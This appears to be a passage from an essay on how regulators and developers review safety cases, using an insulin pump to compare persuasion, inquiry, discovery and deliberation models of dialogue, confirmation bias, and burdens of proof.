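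The reviewer may not add a new criterion after accepting the original one. Prakken's model includes a "context" of knowledge that everyone presupposes, such as the relevant laws in a legal dispute. This context stays fixed throughout the dialogue, and the acceptance criteria in a licensing review naturally belong in it. If a regulator agreed to judge the pump by ALARP and the manufacturer has met that standard, the regulator cannot also demand that the pump be safer than every competitor. It can still object that the hazard log omits allergic reactions. That objection falls under the agreed criterion, because the manufacturer claimed to have reduced the risk from every hazard.

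Proposing a different product is also out of place. A reviewer who would like the company to make an inhaler instead is making a proposal, not objecting to the claim about the pump. The distinction is somewhat less clear when the manufacturer claims that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because that implies that no worthwhile improvement remains. The reviewer may then mention a louder, inexpensive alarm as evidence that the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to respond.

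Hawkins's method allows developers to change the system when a challenge succeeds, so suppose the manufacturer responds by fitting the louder alarm. Strictly speaking, it has withdrawn its claim about the old pump and made a claim about a new one. The reviewer's earlier concessions may not apply to the new pump. For example, the reviewer had already accepted the battery, but the louder alarm might drain it.

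A ban on new criteria does little good if the old criteria are vague. Ladkin (2014) gives an example in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets developers reuse software that is "proven in use" if they have adequate documentation and the new conditions are sufficiently close to the old ones. According to Ladkin, most people do not know how much documentation is adequate or how close the conditions must be. Assessors come under pressure to accept too little, and suppliers face rejection on grounds they do not understand. Neither side can tell when the reviewer must concede. Ladkin's remedy is to specify the required evidence, which he and his colleagues had been trying to do for nearly four years.

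A regulator may also discover during a review that a clear criterion is too lenient. It should then say so and reopen discussion of the standard, which means leaving the persuasion dialogue. That is better than pretending that the manufacturer has failed the original test.

### Critical questions as ready-made challenges

A reviewer can draw legitimate challenges from the critical questions that Yuan and Kelly attach to their argument patterns. The table applies some of these questions to the insulin pump.

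| The manufacturer's argument | Questions for the reviewer to ask |
|---|---|
| We have addressed all identified hazards, so the pump is acceptably safe. | How complete is the list? How accurate is each entry? Are the controls adequate? |
| In 400 tests, no dose exceeded maxDose. | How rigorous were the tests? Did the testers carry them out properly? |
| The pump operated safely in 1,000 person-hours of validation testing. | Did the tests reflect real use? Is the result statistically significant? Did the testers carry them out properly? |
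| The pump has redundant batteries, so power failure is unlikely. | Is their common specification correct? Do the batteries have different designs? |
| The testers followed a published standard. | Does the standard apply here? Did the testers have enough experience? Were they short of time or money? |

Yuan and Kelly's paper uses an accident to illustrate the question of whether the hazard list is complete. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its brakes did not work for about nine seconds. A safety feature prevented braking until both wheels were on the ground, since braking in the air can be dangerous. But a crosswind had tilted the plane, and it landed on one wheel. The plane ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and began to burn. The designers had overlooked the hazard of braking too late.

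The question about statistical significance is also hard to answer. Suppose that each of the 1,000 person-hours of validation testing was an hour of pump operation, that no dangerous failure occurred, and that such failures happen at a constant rate. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is −ln(0.05)/1,000, or about 0.003 failures per hour. A patient who wears the pump all year uses it for 8,760 hours, so the validation tests alone cannot rule out 26 dangerous failures per patient per year. The manufacturer needs other evidence, such as the formal verification of the dose limit, to support a claim that the rate is lower.

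A reviewer can also challenge the developer's answer to a critical question. Yuan and Kelly suggest that developers can defend a hazard list by appealing to their engineers' experience. The reviewer can then ask Walton's critical questions about expert opinion, which Yuan and Kelly reproduce, including whether the engineer is an expert in this particular field, whether other experts agree, and whether the opinion rests on evidence. A manufacturer should be able to answer these questions if its hazard analysis is good, but will struggle if it relied on somebody's reputation.

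Yuan and Kelly think that such questions might have prevented the Nimrod accident. The Nimrod safety case classified a fuel leak as "Improbable" because service records showed a past rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. A reviewer could have asked whether the records were a good source, whether other sources were consistent with them, and whether the aircraft had changed. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the records might have missed minor leaks, that maintenance staff thought leaks were far more frequent, and that engineers had modified the aircraft for in-flight refuelling.

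Yuan and Kelly already had the inquiry's findings when they matched criticisms to questions. A reviewer before the accident could have asked the same questions and received reassuring answers. Reviewers can use the questions to see where an argument of a given type is likely to be weak, but someone still has to talk to the maintenance staff.

### What the developer may leave out

A party to a persuasion dialogue need not volunteer evidence against its own side, so the reviewer has to ask for it. Prakken's list of moves includes a question that asks whether another participant thinks something is the case. A reviewer can use it to ask the developer whether the pump has ever exceeded maxDose in a test.

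If the pump has done what the reviewer asks about, the manufacturer must not say no. The formal rules do not guarantee this, because a party's commitments need not match its beliefs. Prakken's example is a guilty defendant who publicly maintains his innocence. A safety review cannot work this way, because the reviewer has to take many of the developer's premises on trust. The developer therefore needs an additional duty to answer direct questions truthfully, which could come from the law or from the regulator's conditions for accepting a submission.

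Even with this duty, much depends on the reviewer thinking of the right question. "How many tests did you run, and what happened in each?" is likely to get a much more useful answer than "Did the pump pass its tests?"

### Software for conducting the review

Yuan and Kelly (2011) left open which dialogue model would suit safety reviews. In *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, Yuan, Kelly and Xu (2015) studied five established models, found strengths and drawbacks among them, and designed a new one that supports persuasion and information-seeking. They then built a prototype program that uses the model to guide people through a review.

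A review needs both information-seeking and persuasion dialogues. "What does maxDose stand for?" is a request for information, whereas "Why is maxDose low enough?" is a challenge. A reviewer usually has to ask for information before they know what to doubt. If the program treated every question as a challenge, the manufacturer would have to defend claims that nobody disputed. Prakken observes that information-seeking may turn into persuasion when people disagree about whether a source is credible.

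Yuan, Kelly and Xu developed the prototype over several iterations and evaluated it with users. The evaluations suggested that this way of conducting a review is useful. These results are a reason to keep developing the tool, but users' experience of a prototype cannot establish that it makes systems safer, or even that it helps reviewers catch more mistakes. A better test would be to plant known flaws in a safety case, have one group of reviewers examine it with the program and another without, and count the flaws each group finds.

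The program also cannot replace what reviewers know. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) describes safety argument review as manual work that requires expensive expertise. Software can flag a question about the hazard list that the manufacturer has not answered, but a reviewer who has never heard of an allergic reaction to a pump may not think to ask about one.

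### The confirmation bias objection

The most familiar criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to support a predetermined conclusion look for evidence in its favour and tend to ignore evidence against it. This is how Hawkins summarizes the worry of Leveson (2011), who in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* uses "safety case" specifically for an argument for why a system is safe. The criticism applies especially to persuasion, because the developer starts with a conclusion to defend.

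*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is even more pessimistic, stating that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hobbs's own experiment tested only whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure.

Leveson prefers regulators to prescribe the process that developers must follow. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer has to follow it and cannot choose what to tell the regulator. In the same thread, Andrew Rae attributed another concern to her, that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be playing an adversarial role.

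This further concern is the more serious one for a persuasion dialogue. In this model, the developer is already expected to be partisan, and the reviewer is supposed to compensate. If the reviewer comes to see the system as the developer does, nobody is left to doubt the developer's case.

### Do the replies work?

Ladkin first replies that Leveson is misusing the term "confirmation bias". He reserves it for cases where someone believes *A*, acts as if *A* were true, experiences the world accordingly, and ends up believing *A* more strongly for that reason alone. By this definition, a regulator who is too easily impressed by a long document has a problem other than confirmation bias. Leveson objects that his definition differs greatly from the widely accepted one, and psychologists do use the term for various phenomena.

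The dispute over the word does little to help safety cases. Ladkin himself agrees that people may accept a safety case because it is long and because honest, dedicated people worked hard on it. He calls that "a bias worthy of a name", and regulators should worry about it whatever it is called.

White (2014), who had written several safety cases, asked in the same thread whether setting out to argue that a system is safe is bias at all, since hardly anyone would begin without expecting to succeed. This reasonably defends advocacy, because the developer in a persuasion dialogue is supposed to take a side. But it is a weak justification for letting the same expectation decide which tests to run, because reviewers cannot examine results from tests that were never run.

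A better reply is that other kinds of regulation have the same problem. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway's environmental control system, pointed out to Leveson that under every regime a developer makes claims and supplies evidence to a regulator. Developers can select facts under any of them. They can also carry out a required review and document it well without finding anything wrong. Leveson answered that Chambers's document was a final report on a prescribed process, which is not what she means by a safety case.

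Ladkin adds that assessors see much the same arguments and evidence whether or not the submission is called a safety case. Some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, who do not call it a safety case, and to regulators who do. He works with six to twelve professional assessors and has noticed no difference in how they approach the two. He also cites a study in which confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. But Leveson is mainly concerned with missing evidence, and noticing that evidence is missing is different from spotting a fallacy.

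Chambers and Ladkin, like Leveson, rely mostly on professional experience, but they make her claim that a required process is immune to the bias look too strong. A fixed list of tests stops a developer from choosing only the easy ones, and a persuasion dialogue can have the same advantage if the regulator specifies some tests at the opening stage. But a fixed list does not protect against hazards that its writers did not foresee.

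Independent review is the natural answer within the persuasion model, and some experimental evidence supports it. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, subjects tried to work out the rules behind sequences of card plays. They showed less confirmation bias when they were told to disprove their own hypotheses, or when they had a partner who was told to disprove them. Telling people to think of several hypotheses did not help unless they also tried to disprove them. The result suggests that an active opponent is worth having, although guessing the rule in a card game is very different from assessing an insulin pump, and the subjects had no product to sell.

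One doubting reviewer may not be enough. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) discusses an examination of three industrial safety cases that found fallacies, and two reviewers found different flaws. Leveson also doubts that the American government would pay for enough regulators able to evaluate these arguments. Independent review therefore answers the objection about one-sided developers only where reviewers have the skill, time and access to press their doubts. It does not by itself answer the worry about regulators absorbing the developer's outlook, since formally independent regulators may do so too.

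Hawkins tries to deal with the bias before the review. His six-stage method has developers answer the challenges to each level of the argument before they build the next. They can rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence in a piece of evidence or about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor the system in use. He recommends keeping the challenges and responses in the finished safety case so readers can see what the developers considered.

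This has a clear advantage over late review, because a developer who finds a missing hazard early can still redesign the pump. It also fits persuasion quite well, because an advocate who has anticipated objections is better prepared to answer them. The weakness is that developers decide for themselves which challenges are significant and when they have answered them. In Hawkins's example, the team considers whether users might modify the pump, but rejects the challenge because it knows of no credible way to do so and its own pre-release tests show the pump to be tamper-proof. An outside reviewer might have wanted to test the pump independently. BlackBerry QNX goes further than Hawkins and asks engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe*, so that their bias favours finding faults. Both ideas are promising, but Hawkins illustrates his with a worked example and the company describes its own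 practice, so neither has shown that the resulting safety cases are less biased.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, concede that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They offer no process to cure it and call for research into whether, when and how safety cases work. They write that the existing evidence is poor and consists largely of literature reviews, interviews and detailed anecdotes. They sketch a study that would compare a software safety case with a hazard log and with the paperwork for a prescriptive aviation standard, looking at engineers' understanding of the software and at safety events over five years of operation. Such a study would be expensive, and a company is unlikely to pay for the same safety work several times, so they expect case studies of real projects to be more practical.

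Until someone does this research, the best case for persuasion is that a capable and stubborn reviewer can correct for a biased developer, especially a developer who has already had to attack their own argument. A study might find, to use an example from Habli and colleagues, that safety cases bring benefits only when developers expect a regulator to review their work rigorously. If so, a regulator who approved cases too readily would also make the next safety case worse.

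## Review as inquiry: both sides try to find out whether the system is safe

Even a persistent reviewer can only raise doubts that occur to them. According to *LLMs as Judges*, reviewers may have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the arguments and evidence in a safety case, and some end up checking mainly how the document is presented. In an inquiry, the developer would have to help reviewers find this material, because all participants are supposed to share whatever they know that bears on the answer.

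### How an inquiry runs

At the opening stage, the participants agree on a statement to prove or disprove and on a standard of proof. For the insulin pump, the statement might be that the risk from every hazard is below an agreed limit. The participants then collect evidence for and against the statement. At the closing stage, they conclude that they have proved the statement, that they have disproved it, or that they don't have enough evidence to do either.

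Walton thinks the standard of proof should generally be much higher in an inquiry than in a persuasion dialogue, because it tries to settle a question so firmly that nobody has to reopen it. He compares inquiry to what Aristotle called demonstration, in which the premises must be better known than the conclusion, which rules out circular arguments. For example, a manufacturer cannot defend a short test programme by saying that the pump is reliable and then cite the tests to show that it is reliable.

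The manufacturer also no longer carries the burden of proof alone. Walton holds that both sides have the same role in an inquiry, and that all the participants work together to prove or disprove the statement. If a test pump delivers too much insulin, the manufacturer has the same duty as the reviewer to bring this up.

The participants should agree in advance on what will count as evidence. Walton cites Upshur and Colak, who say that medical inquiry needs studies such as randomized trials, with criteria for acceptable evidence set beforehand. In an inquiry into a pump's safety, the participants could likewise decide before testing how many hours to run the pump and what counts as a dangerous failure. Otherwise people on either side could adjust the criteria after seeing the results.

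### When the evidence does not settle the question

On Prakken's definition of persuasion, the reviewer wins if they are not committed to the safety claim when the dialogue ends. This can happen because the pump has turned out to be dangerous or because nobody knows whether it is. Both count as the same result, but a dangerous pump needs a new design, while a pump of unknown safety needs more tests. Redesigning a pump that may already be safe might waste money or introduce new faults.

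Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, which sets out a stricter way of building safety cases, offer a good way to recognize unsettled questions. They ask whether the evidence can discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)],

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. A value near 1 means that the evidence strongly supports the claim, a value near 0 means that it hardly helps, and a negative value means that it counts against the claim.

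Suppose a pump is either good, failing dangerously once in a million hours, or bad, failing dangerously once in 10,000 hours. A patient who wore a bad pump all year would suffer almost one dangerous failure on average. Suppose the manufacturer then runs a pump for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The probability of this is 0.999 for a good pump and 0.905 for a bad one. The measure is therefore (0.999 − 0.905)/(0.999 + 0.905), or about 0.05, and on this evidence alone the proper verdict is "not settled". After 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the measure would be almost 1. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, and think rough judgements such as "low" or "high" are often enough.

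A question can be unsettled because information is missing or because it is inconsistent. *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* describes a model of inquiry in which statements can have four truth values, with strategies for handling both situations. If nobody has tested the pump near a hospital scanner, somebody should run that test. If two laboratories have tested it and disagree, finding out what one of them did wrong may be more useful than running the test a third time.

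A reviewer cannot reach the verdict "not settled" merely by remaining unconvinced. On Walton's account, the participants must show that they cannot prove the claim even after trying exhaustively to collect the available evidence. Even then, the verdict does not determine what should happen to the pump. A manufacturer that fails to persuade a licensing regulator does not get its licence, but an inquiry has no such default. The decision-maker therefore needs a separate rule, such as Buhl and colleagues' presumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Without one, a manufacturer could present "not settled" as a kind of clearance.

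### Accepted statements and later evidence

Walton's strict model of inquiry is "cumulative", which means that once the participants accept a statement, it stays accepted until the closing stage. Persuasion dialogues normally allow participants to retract statements, and require them to do so when the other party proves a statement false.

Because an inquiry is cumulative, participants can build on earlier results without checking them again. But this also means an inquiry has no way to get rid of a mistake, so participants must accept only what they have firmly established.

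Cumulativeness, the rule that participants never withdraw a statement they have accepted, fits badly with a safety case that has to last as long as the system. A redesign need not break this rule, because the new pump gets its own statements. But if pumps already in use start to lose power, the accepted statement that their battery was adequate was false all along, and the participants need to withdraw it. They could keep to the rule by closing the inquiry and beginning another, but that is a weak defence of a rule meant to make reopening unnecessary.

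Some people who work on safety cases expect to reopen them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners, six of whom wanted a "live" case that they could update as the system evolved. Walton regards strict inquiry as one end of a spectrum. He says that where there is more uncertainty and conflict, cumulativeness fails but the participants still cooperate.

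### Black and Hunter's model

Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, built a looser model with medicine in mind, where knowledge is often uncertain, incomplete and inconsistent. Two software agents each have a set of beliefs, any of which can be challenged. Each belief has a rank, with 1 the most trusted, and an argument takes the rank of its least trusted belief.

In their main example, a surgeon must decide whether a patient with breast pain should have a mammogram. One agent represents the patient and the other the surgeon. (Black and Hunter warn readers not to rely on the medical content.)

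| Patient's agent | Surgeon's agent |
|---|---|
| The patient has breast pain (rank 1) | Non-cyclical breast pain calls for a mammogram (rank 3) |
| The pain is non-cyclical (rank 1) | Pregnancy rules out a mammogram (rank 1) |
| The patient is pregnant (rank 2) | |

Neither agent alone can construct an argument about the mammogram. They combine the facts about the pain with the surgeon's rule to get a rank 3 argument in favour. The patient's agent has nothing to add and moves to close. The surgeon's agent instead raises the rule about pregnancy, and the patient's agent reports that the patient is pregnant. This produces a rank 2 argument against the mammogram, which defeats the argument in favour.

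The surgeon's agent supplied the rule that favoured a mammogram and then the rule that defeated it. Black and Hunter contrast this with adversarial settings such as law, where participants typically defend their own arguments. In Black and Hunter's system, an agent may move to close the dialogue only when it has no other relevant move left, and the dialogue ends only when both agents move to close it. In this kind of dialogue, a counterargument is relevant if it would change the tree of arguments and counterarguments that the agents are building.

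Black and Hunter compare the result of a dialogue with what a single agent would conclude if it held all the beliefs of both agents. They prove that their dialogues always end and always reach the same conclusion as this single agent. The agents could instead exchange all their beliefs, but this might violate someone's privacy or take too much communication. A pump manufacturer with trade secrets has similar reasons to share only what is relevant.

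The benchmark shows whether the conversation lost any relevant information that the participants had, but not whether they had enough. Suppose the manufacturer knows which adhesive is in the pump, and the reviewer knows that this adhesive causes allergic reactions. A good inquiry will combine these facts. If nobody knows about the reactions, a single agent with everyone's beliefs will not know either, and the inquiry can match the benchmark while missing the hazard. Black and Hunter add that the benchmark is ideal only if the agents are equally expert. When a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, it might be better to ignore the student's beliefs.

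The model also distinguishes fewer outcomes than Walton's three verdicts do. The mammogram dialogue ends with no acceptable argument for a mammogram, but it would end the same way if the agents had no evidence. To tell the two cases apart, the agents would need another dialogue about the opposite claim.

The model is still partly cumulative, since the agents' beliefs do not change during a dialogue and nothing they assert is removed from the record. But a better argument can overturn an accepted conclusion. Safety cases similarly need a permanent record of the evidence and a verdict that can change.

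### Which challenges are legitimate

Anyone in an inquiry may bring up any relevant evidence, and the developer may bring up evidence against its own case. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so Bloomfield and Rushby restate the claim that a system "passed N tests" as N successive successes with no other failures observed. In an inquiry, the pump manufacturer should tell the other participants from the start whether its pump passed the 400 dose tests in a row and whether it observed any other failures.

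Participants may also ask each other to search further. These requests need a limit, or a reviewer could keep the inquiry open for ever. A sensible test is whether the search could change the verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby's similar "indefeasibility" criterion requires that people have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They can leave minor doubts unresolved if they have examined and consciously accepted them.

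This is hard to apply in practice. Black and Hunter's dialogues always end because the agents have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat themselves, but engineers can always run another test. In interviews with Diemert and colleagues, some practitioners complained that they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) may help, since it classifies defeaters drawn from public safety cases, though it leaves user testing to future work. A reviewer could use it to check that they had covered the familiar problems, but they would still have to look for unfamiliar ones.

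The complaint that a reviewer "has not shown harm" is out of place in an inquiry. Showing harm is not the reviewer's job alone, and if nobody has shown either harm or safety, the question is unsettled. It is more useful for the manufacturer to explain where it looked for harm. If doctors closely monitored thousands of patients for a year and found no overdoses, that is good evidence of safety, because a dangerous pump would probably have caused some. A lack of reports is very weak evidence if nobody monitored the patients.

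### Finding the hazards in the first place

An inquiry needs a claim to test, and engineers looking for hazards may not have one yet. They ask what could go wrong with the pump, and "allergic reaction" becomes a topic only when somebody thinks of it. McBurney and Parsons proposed discovery dialogue for such situations in *Chance Discovery Using Dialectical Argumentation* (2001).

Their motivating example is the British railway network, which privatization had split among more than 100 companies, by one estimate. In October 2000, faulty track derailed a train at Hatfield, killing four people and injuring 70. The contractor that inspected the track had apparently known about the fault, so Hatfield is a slightly awkward example of a need for discovery. The companies needed to share what they knew and act on it.

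A simplified example about flooding on the Clarence River in Australia fits better. Two agents report rain on different tributaries, and one of them infers that the river may flood. Although nobody had set out to investigate tides, an agent at the river mouth then asks whether a high tide is due, because that would make the flood much worse.

McBurney and Parsons divide a discovery dialogue into ten stages, including sharing knowledge, discussing how harm could come about, inferring consequences and proposing tests. Participants can move back and forth between stages, but they must share some knowledge and discuss mechanisms before they infer consequences. They also choose criteria for which discoveries matter, whereas in a pure inquiry they would set their preferences aside. A hazard team can therefore concentrate on overdoses and ignore a rattling casing. Walton notes that a discovery dialogue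 has no global burden of proof.

In *Risk Agoras* (2000), McBurney and Parsons had already designed a system for debating whether a chemical causes cancer. The debate starts from a given claim, and they do not call it a discovery dialogue, but some of its features would suit hazard identification. Anyone may take part, and participants can ask what follows from a statement as well as what supports it. For instance, pump engineers could ask what would happen if the sensor lost contact with the skin. McBurney and Parsons hope that tracing consequences will bring out knowledge that people have but have not yet put into words.

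The same system is also useful for testing a hazard once someone has found it. Participants may challenge a claim, its grounds, the reasoning behind it or the degree of confidence in it. They can contest a claim by saying that it deserves less confidence, without asserting the opposite. Its defender can respond by narrowing or withdrawing it. A claim is "confirmed" when it has a consistent argument that nobody has rebutted or undercut, but a later argument can overturn this "provisional proof".

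An invented debate shows a weakness in these rules. One participant argues that a chemical causes cancer in humans because it does so in rats, and the claim becomes "confirmed". Another replies that the human body produces the chemical naturally and that such chemicals do not cause cancer, which reduces the claim to "plausible". Someone then points out that rats also produce it naturally and still get cancer. The reply now looks very weak, but the original claim stays "plausible", because under these rules an objection counts even after it has been defeated. Black and Hunter's tree avoids this problem, since a defeated counterargument no longer counts against the claim. A safety review should work the same way, or one defeated objection could hold up a good pump indefinitely.

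For the insulin pump, "What could go wrong?" calls for discovery, and "Is the risk of infection below the limit?" calls for inquiry. It is less clear how to treat the claim that the hazard list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence of completeness whenever a safety argument addresses hazards one by one from a list. People can inquire into whether the list is complete, but the evidence often will not settle the question. The best response may then be to go back and look for more hazards.

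### Inquiry duties in existing practice

Defence Standard 00-56 sets out the British defence policy of trying to refute safety cases. Yuan and Kelly quote a clause from its 2004 issue that defines counter-evidence as evidence that could undermine "a previously accepted argument". The clause makes searching for counter-evidence, analysing it and acting on it part of safety management, and requires the safety case to document this work. Both requirements suit a non-cumulative inquiry, because accepted arguments remain open to challenge and a project has to record evidence against its own safety case.

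The clause does not specify who should do the challenging. Everyone shares that duty in an inquiry, but on a large project people can easily leave it to somebody else.

Engineers also have notations for recording challenges. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used way of drawing safety arguments, has a "dialectic extension" that lets them add claims and evidence against part of an argument and mark what has been defeated. For example, an engineer could add the objection that all 400 tests behind the overdose claim used the same blood sugar reading. Anyone reading the diagram would then see the objection next to the claim.

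Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest a "countercase", a safety case for the claim that the system is *not* acceptably safe. A company could give this task to a separate team, partly to counteract confirmation bias. The team would need only one strong defeater to succeed. But a completely independent team might produce irrelevant objections, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest deriving some of the countercase from the original safety case. For a claim that redundant batteries prevent power failure, for example, the team would ask how both batteries could fail. A team that relied too heavily on this method would probably miss whatever the original safety case left out.

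Some evidence suggests that looking for defeaters is worthwhile. Of the 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study, 12 had experience with them. One worked for an organization that had produced a safety case for each release of its product. When its engineers deliberately looked for defeaters for the first time, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, roughly a dozen of which they could not easily fix. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so we can't tell from the study how often the method works.

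Some practitioners were reluctant to leave resolved defeaters in the finished safety case because they worried about undue criticism from readers unfamiliar with the technique. In an inquiry, readers would want to see which doubts the engineers had considered and how they had answered them. The worry makes more sense if practitioners expect an opponent.

### Can a developer with money at stake be an inquirer?

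Developers often face an opponent and may lose a lot of money if a review goes badly, which is the main objection to treating safety review as an inquiry. McBurney and Parsons largely concede this for discovery dialogue. They assume that participants see no conflict between their interests and share information fully, but admit that this will not be true in many real cases, including their own railway example. They expect that persuasion dialogues could model people who are unwilling to share.

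The mammogram example shows that a conclusion can depend on a single missing fact. If the patient's agent had concealed the pregnancy, the argument for a mammogram would have stood, and the surgeon's agent would have had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

One reply is that motives matter less than conduct. According to *Inquiry*, a book on critical thinking, people who want to win an argument are still inquiring if they follow the rules of cooperative argument, which include being willing to concede to the most defensible position. This seems right, but a manufacturer has more reason to break the disclosure rule than any other, and reviewers may never find out that it has done so.

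Regulators could make concealment harder by requiring a manufacturer to register each test before running it and to report every result, and by inspecting the raw data. The reviewer could then ask about any registered test that had no reported result. The reviewer would also need the power to order tests that the manufacturer had chosen not to run.

Developers also have their own reasons to look for faults, since a dangerous pump can lead to recalls and lawsuits. This incentive to cooperate is weaker when a problem is expensive to fix or unlikely to come to light. The dozen difficult problems in Diemert and colleagues' interview are a better test of a company's honesty than the ones its engineers could fix immediately.

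Inquiry is therefore most realistic early in development, when people inside the company can still save money by finding a hazard. Just before launch, a regulator would be unwise to rely on the manufacturer's willingness to cooperate. The regulator can treat the manufacturer as an advocate and still require full disclosure, the most useful rule of inquiry, as a condition of the licence.

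## Review as deliberation: the parties decide what to do with the system

Even with full disclosure, the evidence may leave open whether the pump is safe. Patients need insulin in the meantime, so somebody has to choose between the pump and whatever patients would use without it. People who make such a choice together are deliberating. McBurney and Parsons, in *Intelligent Systems to Support Deliberative Democracy in Environmental Regulation*, argue that public deliberation is particularly well suited to decisions about the health and environmental risks of new technologies.

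A deliberation starts from a question instead of a claim. "What should the hospital do about its pumps?" has as many answers as people can think of, whereas "Is the pump acceptably safe?" has only three: yes, no and not settled. The hospital could also do nothing, which Walton, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, count as a course of action because it has consequences too.

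Deliberation changes what the parties can do when they are in doubt. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, discusses an old example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A man finds a purse on a crowded sidewalk, a stranger claims it, and the man keeps it until the stranger describes exactly what is in it. Walton classifies this as persuasion about who owns the purse. While the man is in doubt, his easy default is to keep the purse, much as a licensing regulator can withhold approval from an unproven pump. People who are deliberating have no safe default of this kind, since patients may come to harm while they wait.

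### The eight stages

*The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, by McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, presents the first formal framework for deliberation dialogues, which has eight stages. The table applies these stages to an invented case in which a hospital has 200 patients on insulin pumps and three of the pumps lost power last month.

| Stage | What the participants do | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
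| Open | Raise a governing question | What should we do about the pumps? |
| Inform | Share facts, goals, values, limits on possible actions and criteria for judging proposals | Three of 200 pumps failed; no patient may go without insulin |
| Propose | Suggest possible actions | Withdraw the pumps, replace the batteries, hand out spare injection pens, or carry on |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals from various perspectives | Withdrawal would put 200 people back on injections |
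| Revise | Change goals, limits or proposals in the light of the comments | Replace the oldest batteries first |
| Recommend | Put an option forward for acceptance or rejection | An engineer recommends new batteries for the oldest pumps and pens for everyone |
| Confirm | Accept the option by an agreed procedure | Everyone agrees |
| Close | End the dialogue | The hospital orders the batteries |

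Real deliberations are less orderly. If a fourth pump fails during the meeting, the participants have to go back and reconsider. *Missing phases of deliberation dialogue for real applications* extends the model to cover circumstances that change while people are talking, and proposes criteria for when they should stop deliberating.

Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, point out that in the confirm stage the first recommendation to win unanimous approval ends the dialogue, even if everybody would have preferred another one. If the engineer had recommended the injection pens alone, everyone might have accepted that, and the group would never have voted on the batteries. A safety group should therefore compare all its options before anybody recommends one. Requiring unanimity also favours inaction, because a single objector can keep the failing pumps in use. The model allows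 other procedures, such as a majority vote, and a group that expects disagreement about an urgent hazard would do better to choose one of those.

### Who has to prove what

Nobody has a burden of proof when a deliberation opens. In Walton's notation, a burden of proof requires a claim *T* for someone to prove, and the hospital has so far only asked a question, so neither the manufacturer nor the engineer has to prove that the pumps are safe or dangerous.

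Making a proposal creates what Walton calls a "burden of defending or justifying a proposal". In the formal model, one participant can invoke this burden by asking another to justify a statement. The other must then either retract the statement or try to persuade the questioner that it is true. Suppose the engineer proposes new batteries and says that they last three days. A doctor asks for a justification, the engineer produces a test record, the doctor accepts it, and the group goes back to comparing options. The engineer and the doctor briefly entered a persuasion dialogue embedded in the deliberation, but the engineer only had to establish how long the batteries last, not that the pump is acceptably safe.

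Theorists disagree about when this burden begins. In McBurney and colleagues' model, participants can demand a justification at the inform and consider stages, but once somebody recommends an option, they only vote on it. Walton thinks the burden begins later, when people start to advocate one option as the best. He treats their earlier ideas as brainstorming, in which they may point out weaknesses in their own suggestions. He and two co-authors later held that a proposal should remain under consideration even if its proposer cannot defend it, because new information may make it defensible or the alternatives may run out.

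Godden and Wells object that this places too light a burden on proposers. In their account, someone who *proposes* an action must be ready to show that the group can take it, and someone who *recommends* an action must show that the group should take it. They distinguish worldly, deontic, instrumental and practical aspects of whether an action is possible. At the hospital, people could fairly ask whether anyone makes a compatible battery, whether the rules allow the hospital to fit it, and whether it would stop the power failures.

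Their division suits safety work. A nurse can suggest spare pens without having to prove they are the best answer. But a manufacturer cannot delay a withdrawal for months by mentioning a software update unless it can show the update is feasible.

The standard of proof changes too. Walton adopts one called "best choice", which an option meets if no alternative currently has better arguments, even if its lead is narrow. He tests this on a debate in Rhode Island over whether to introduce no-fault car insurance. Supporters said it would lower premiums, while opponents said it would not and that good drivers would end up paying for bad ones. In Walton's reconstruction, the two sides soon start telling each other who has to prove what.

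Walton argues that the disruption caused by a change is just one more of its bad consequences, and so is no reason to settle such quarrels by requiring whoever wants the change to show that it is a big improvement. The hospital should likewise count the disruption of replacing its batteries once, as a disadvantage of replacing them, and not add a presumption in favour of the old ones.

### When the possible harm is severe

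Walton's hardest case concerns imported drug ingredients. Contaminated heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, had killed patients in the United States. A member of an energy and commerce committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that a shipment was unsafe, and suggested that the importer should have to prove it safe. This suggestion is close to the precautionary principle. On Walton's rough definition, the principle places the burden of proof on those who advocate an action if it might cause severe or irreversible harm and there is no conclusive evidence that it would not.

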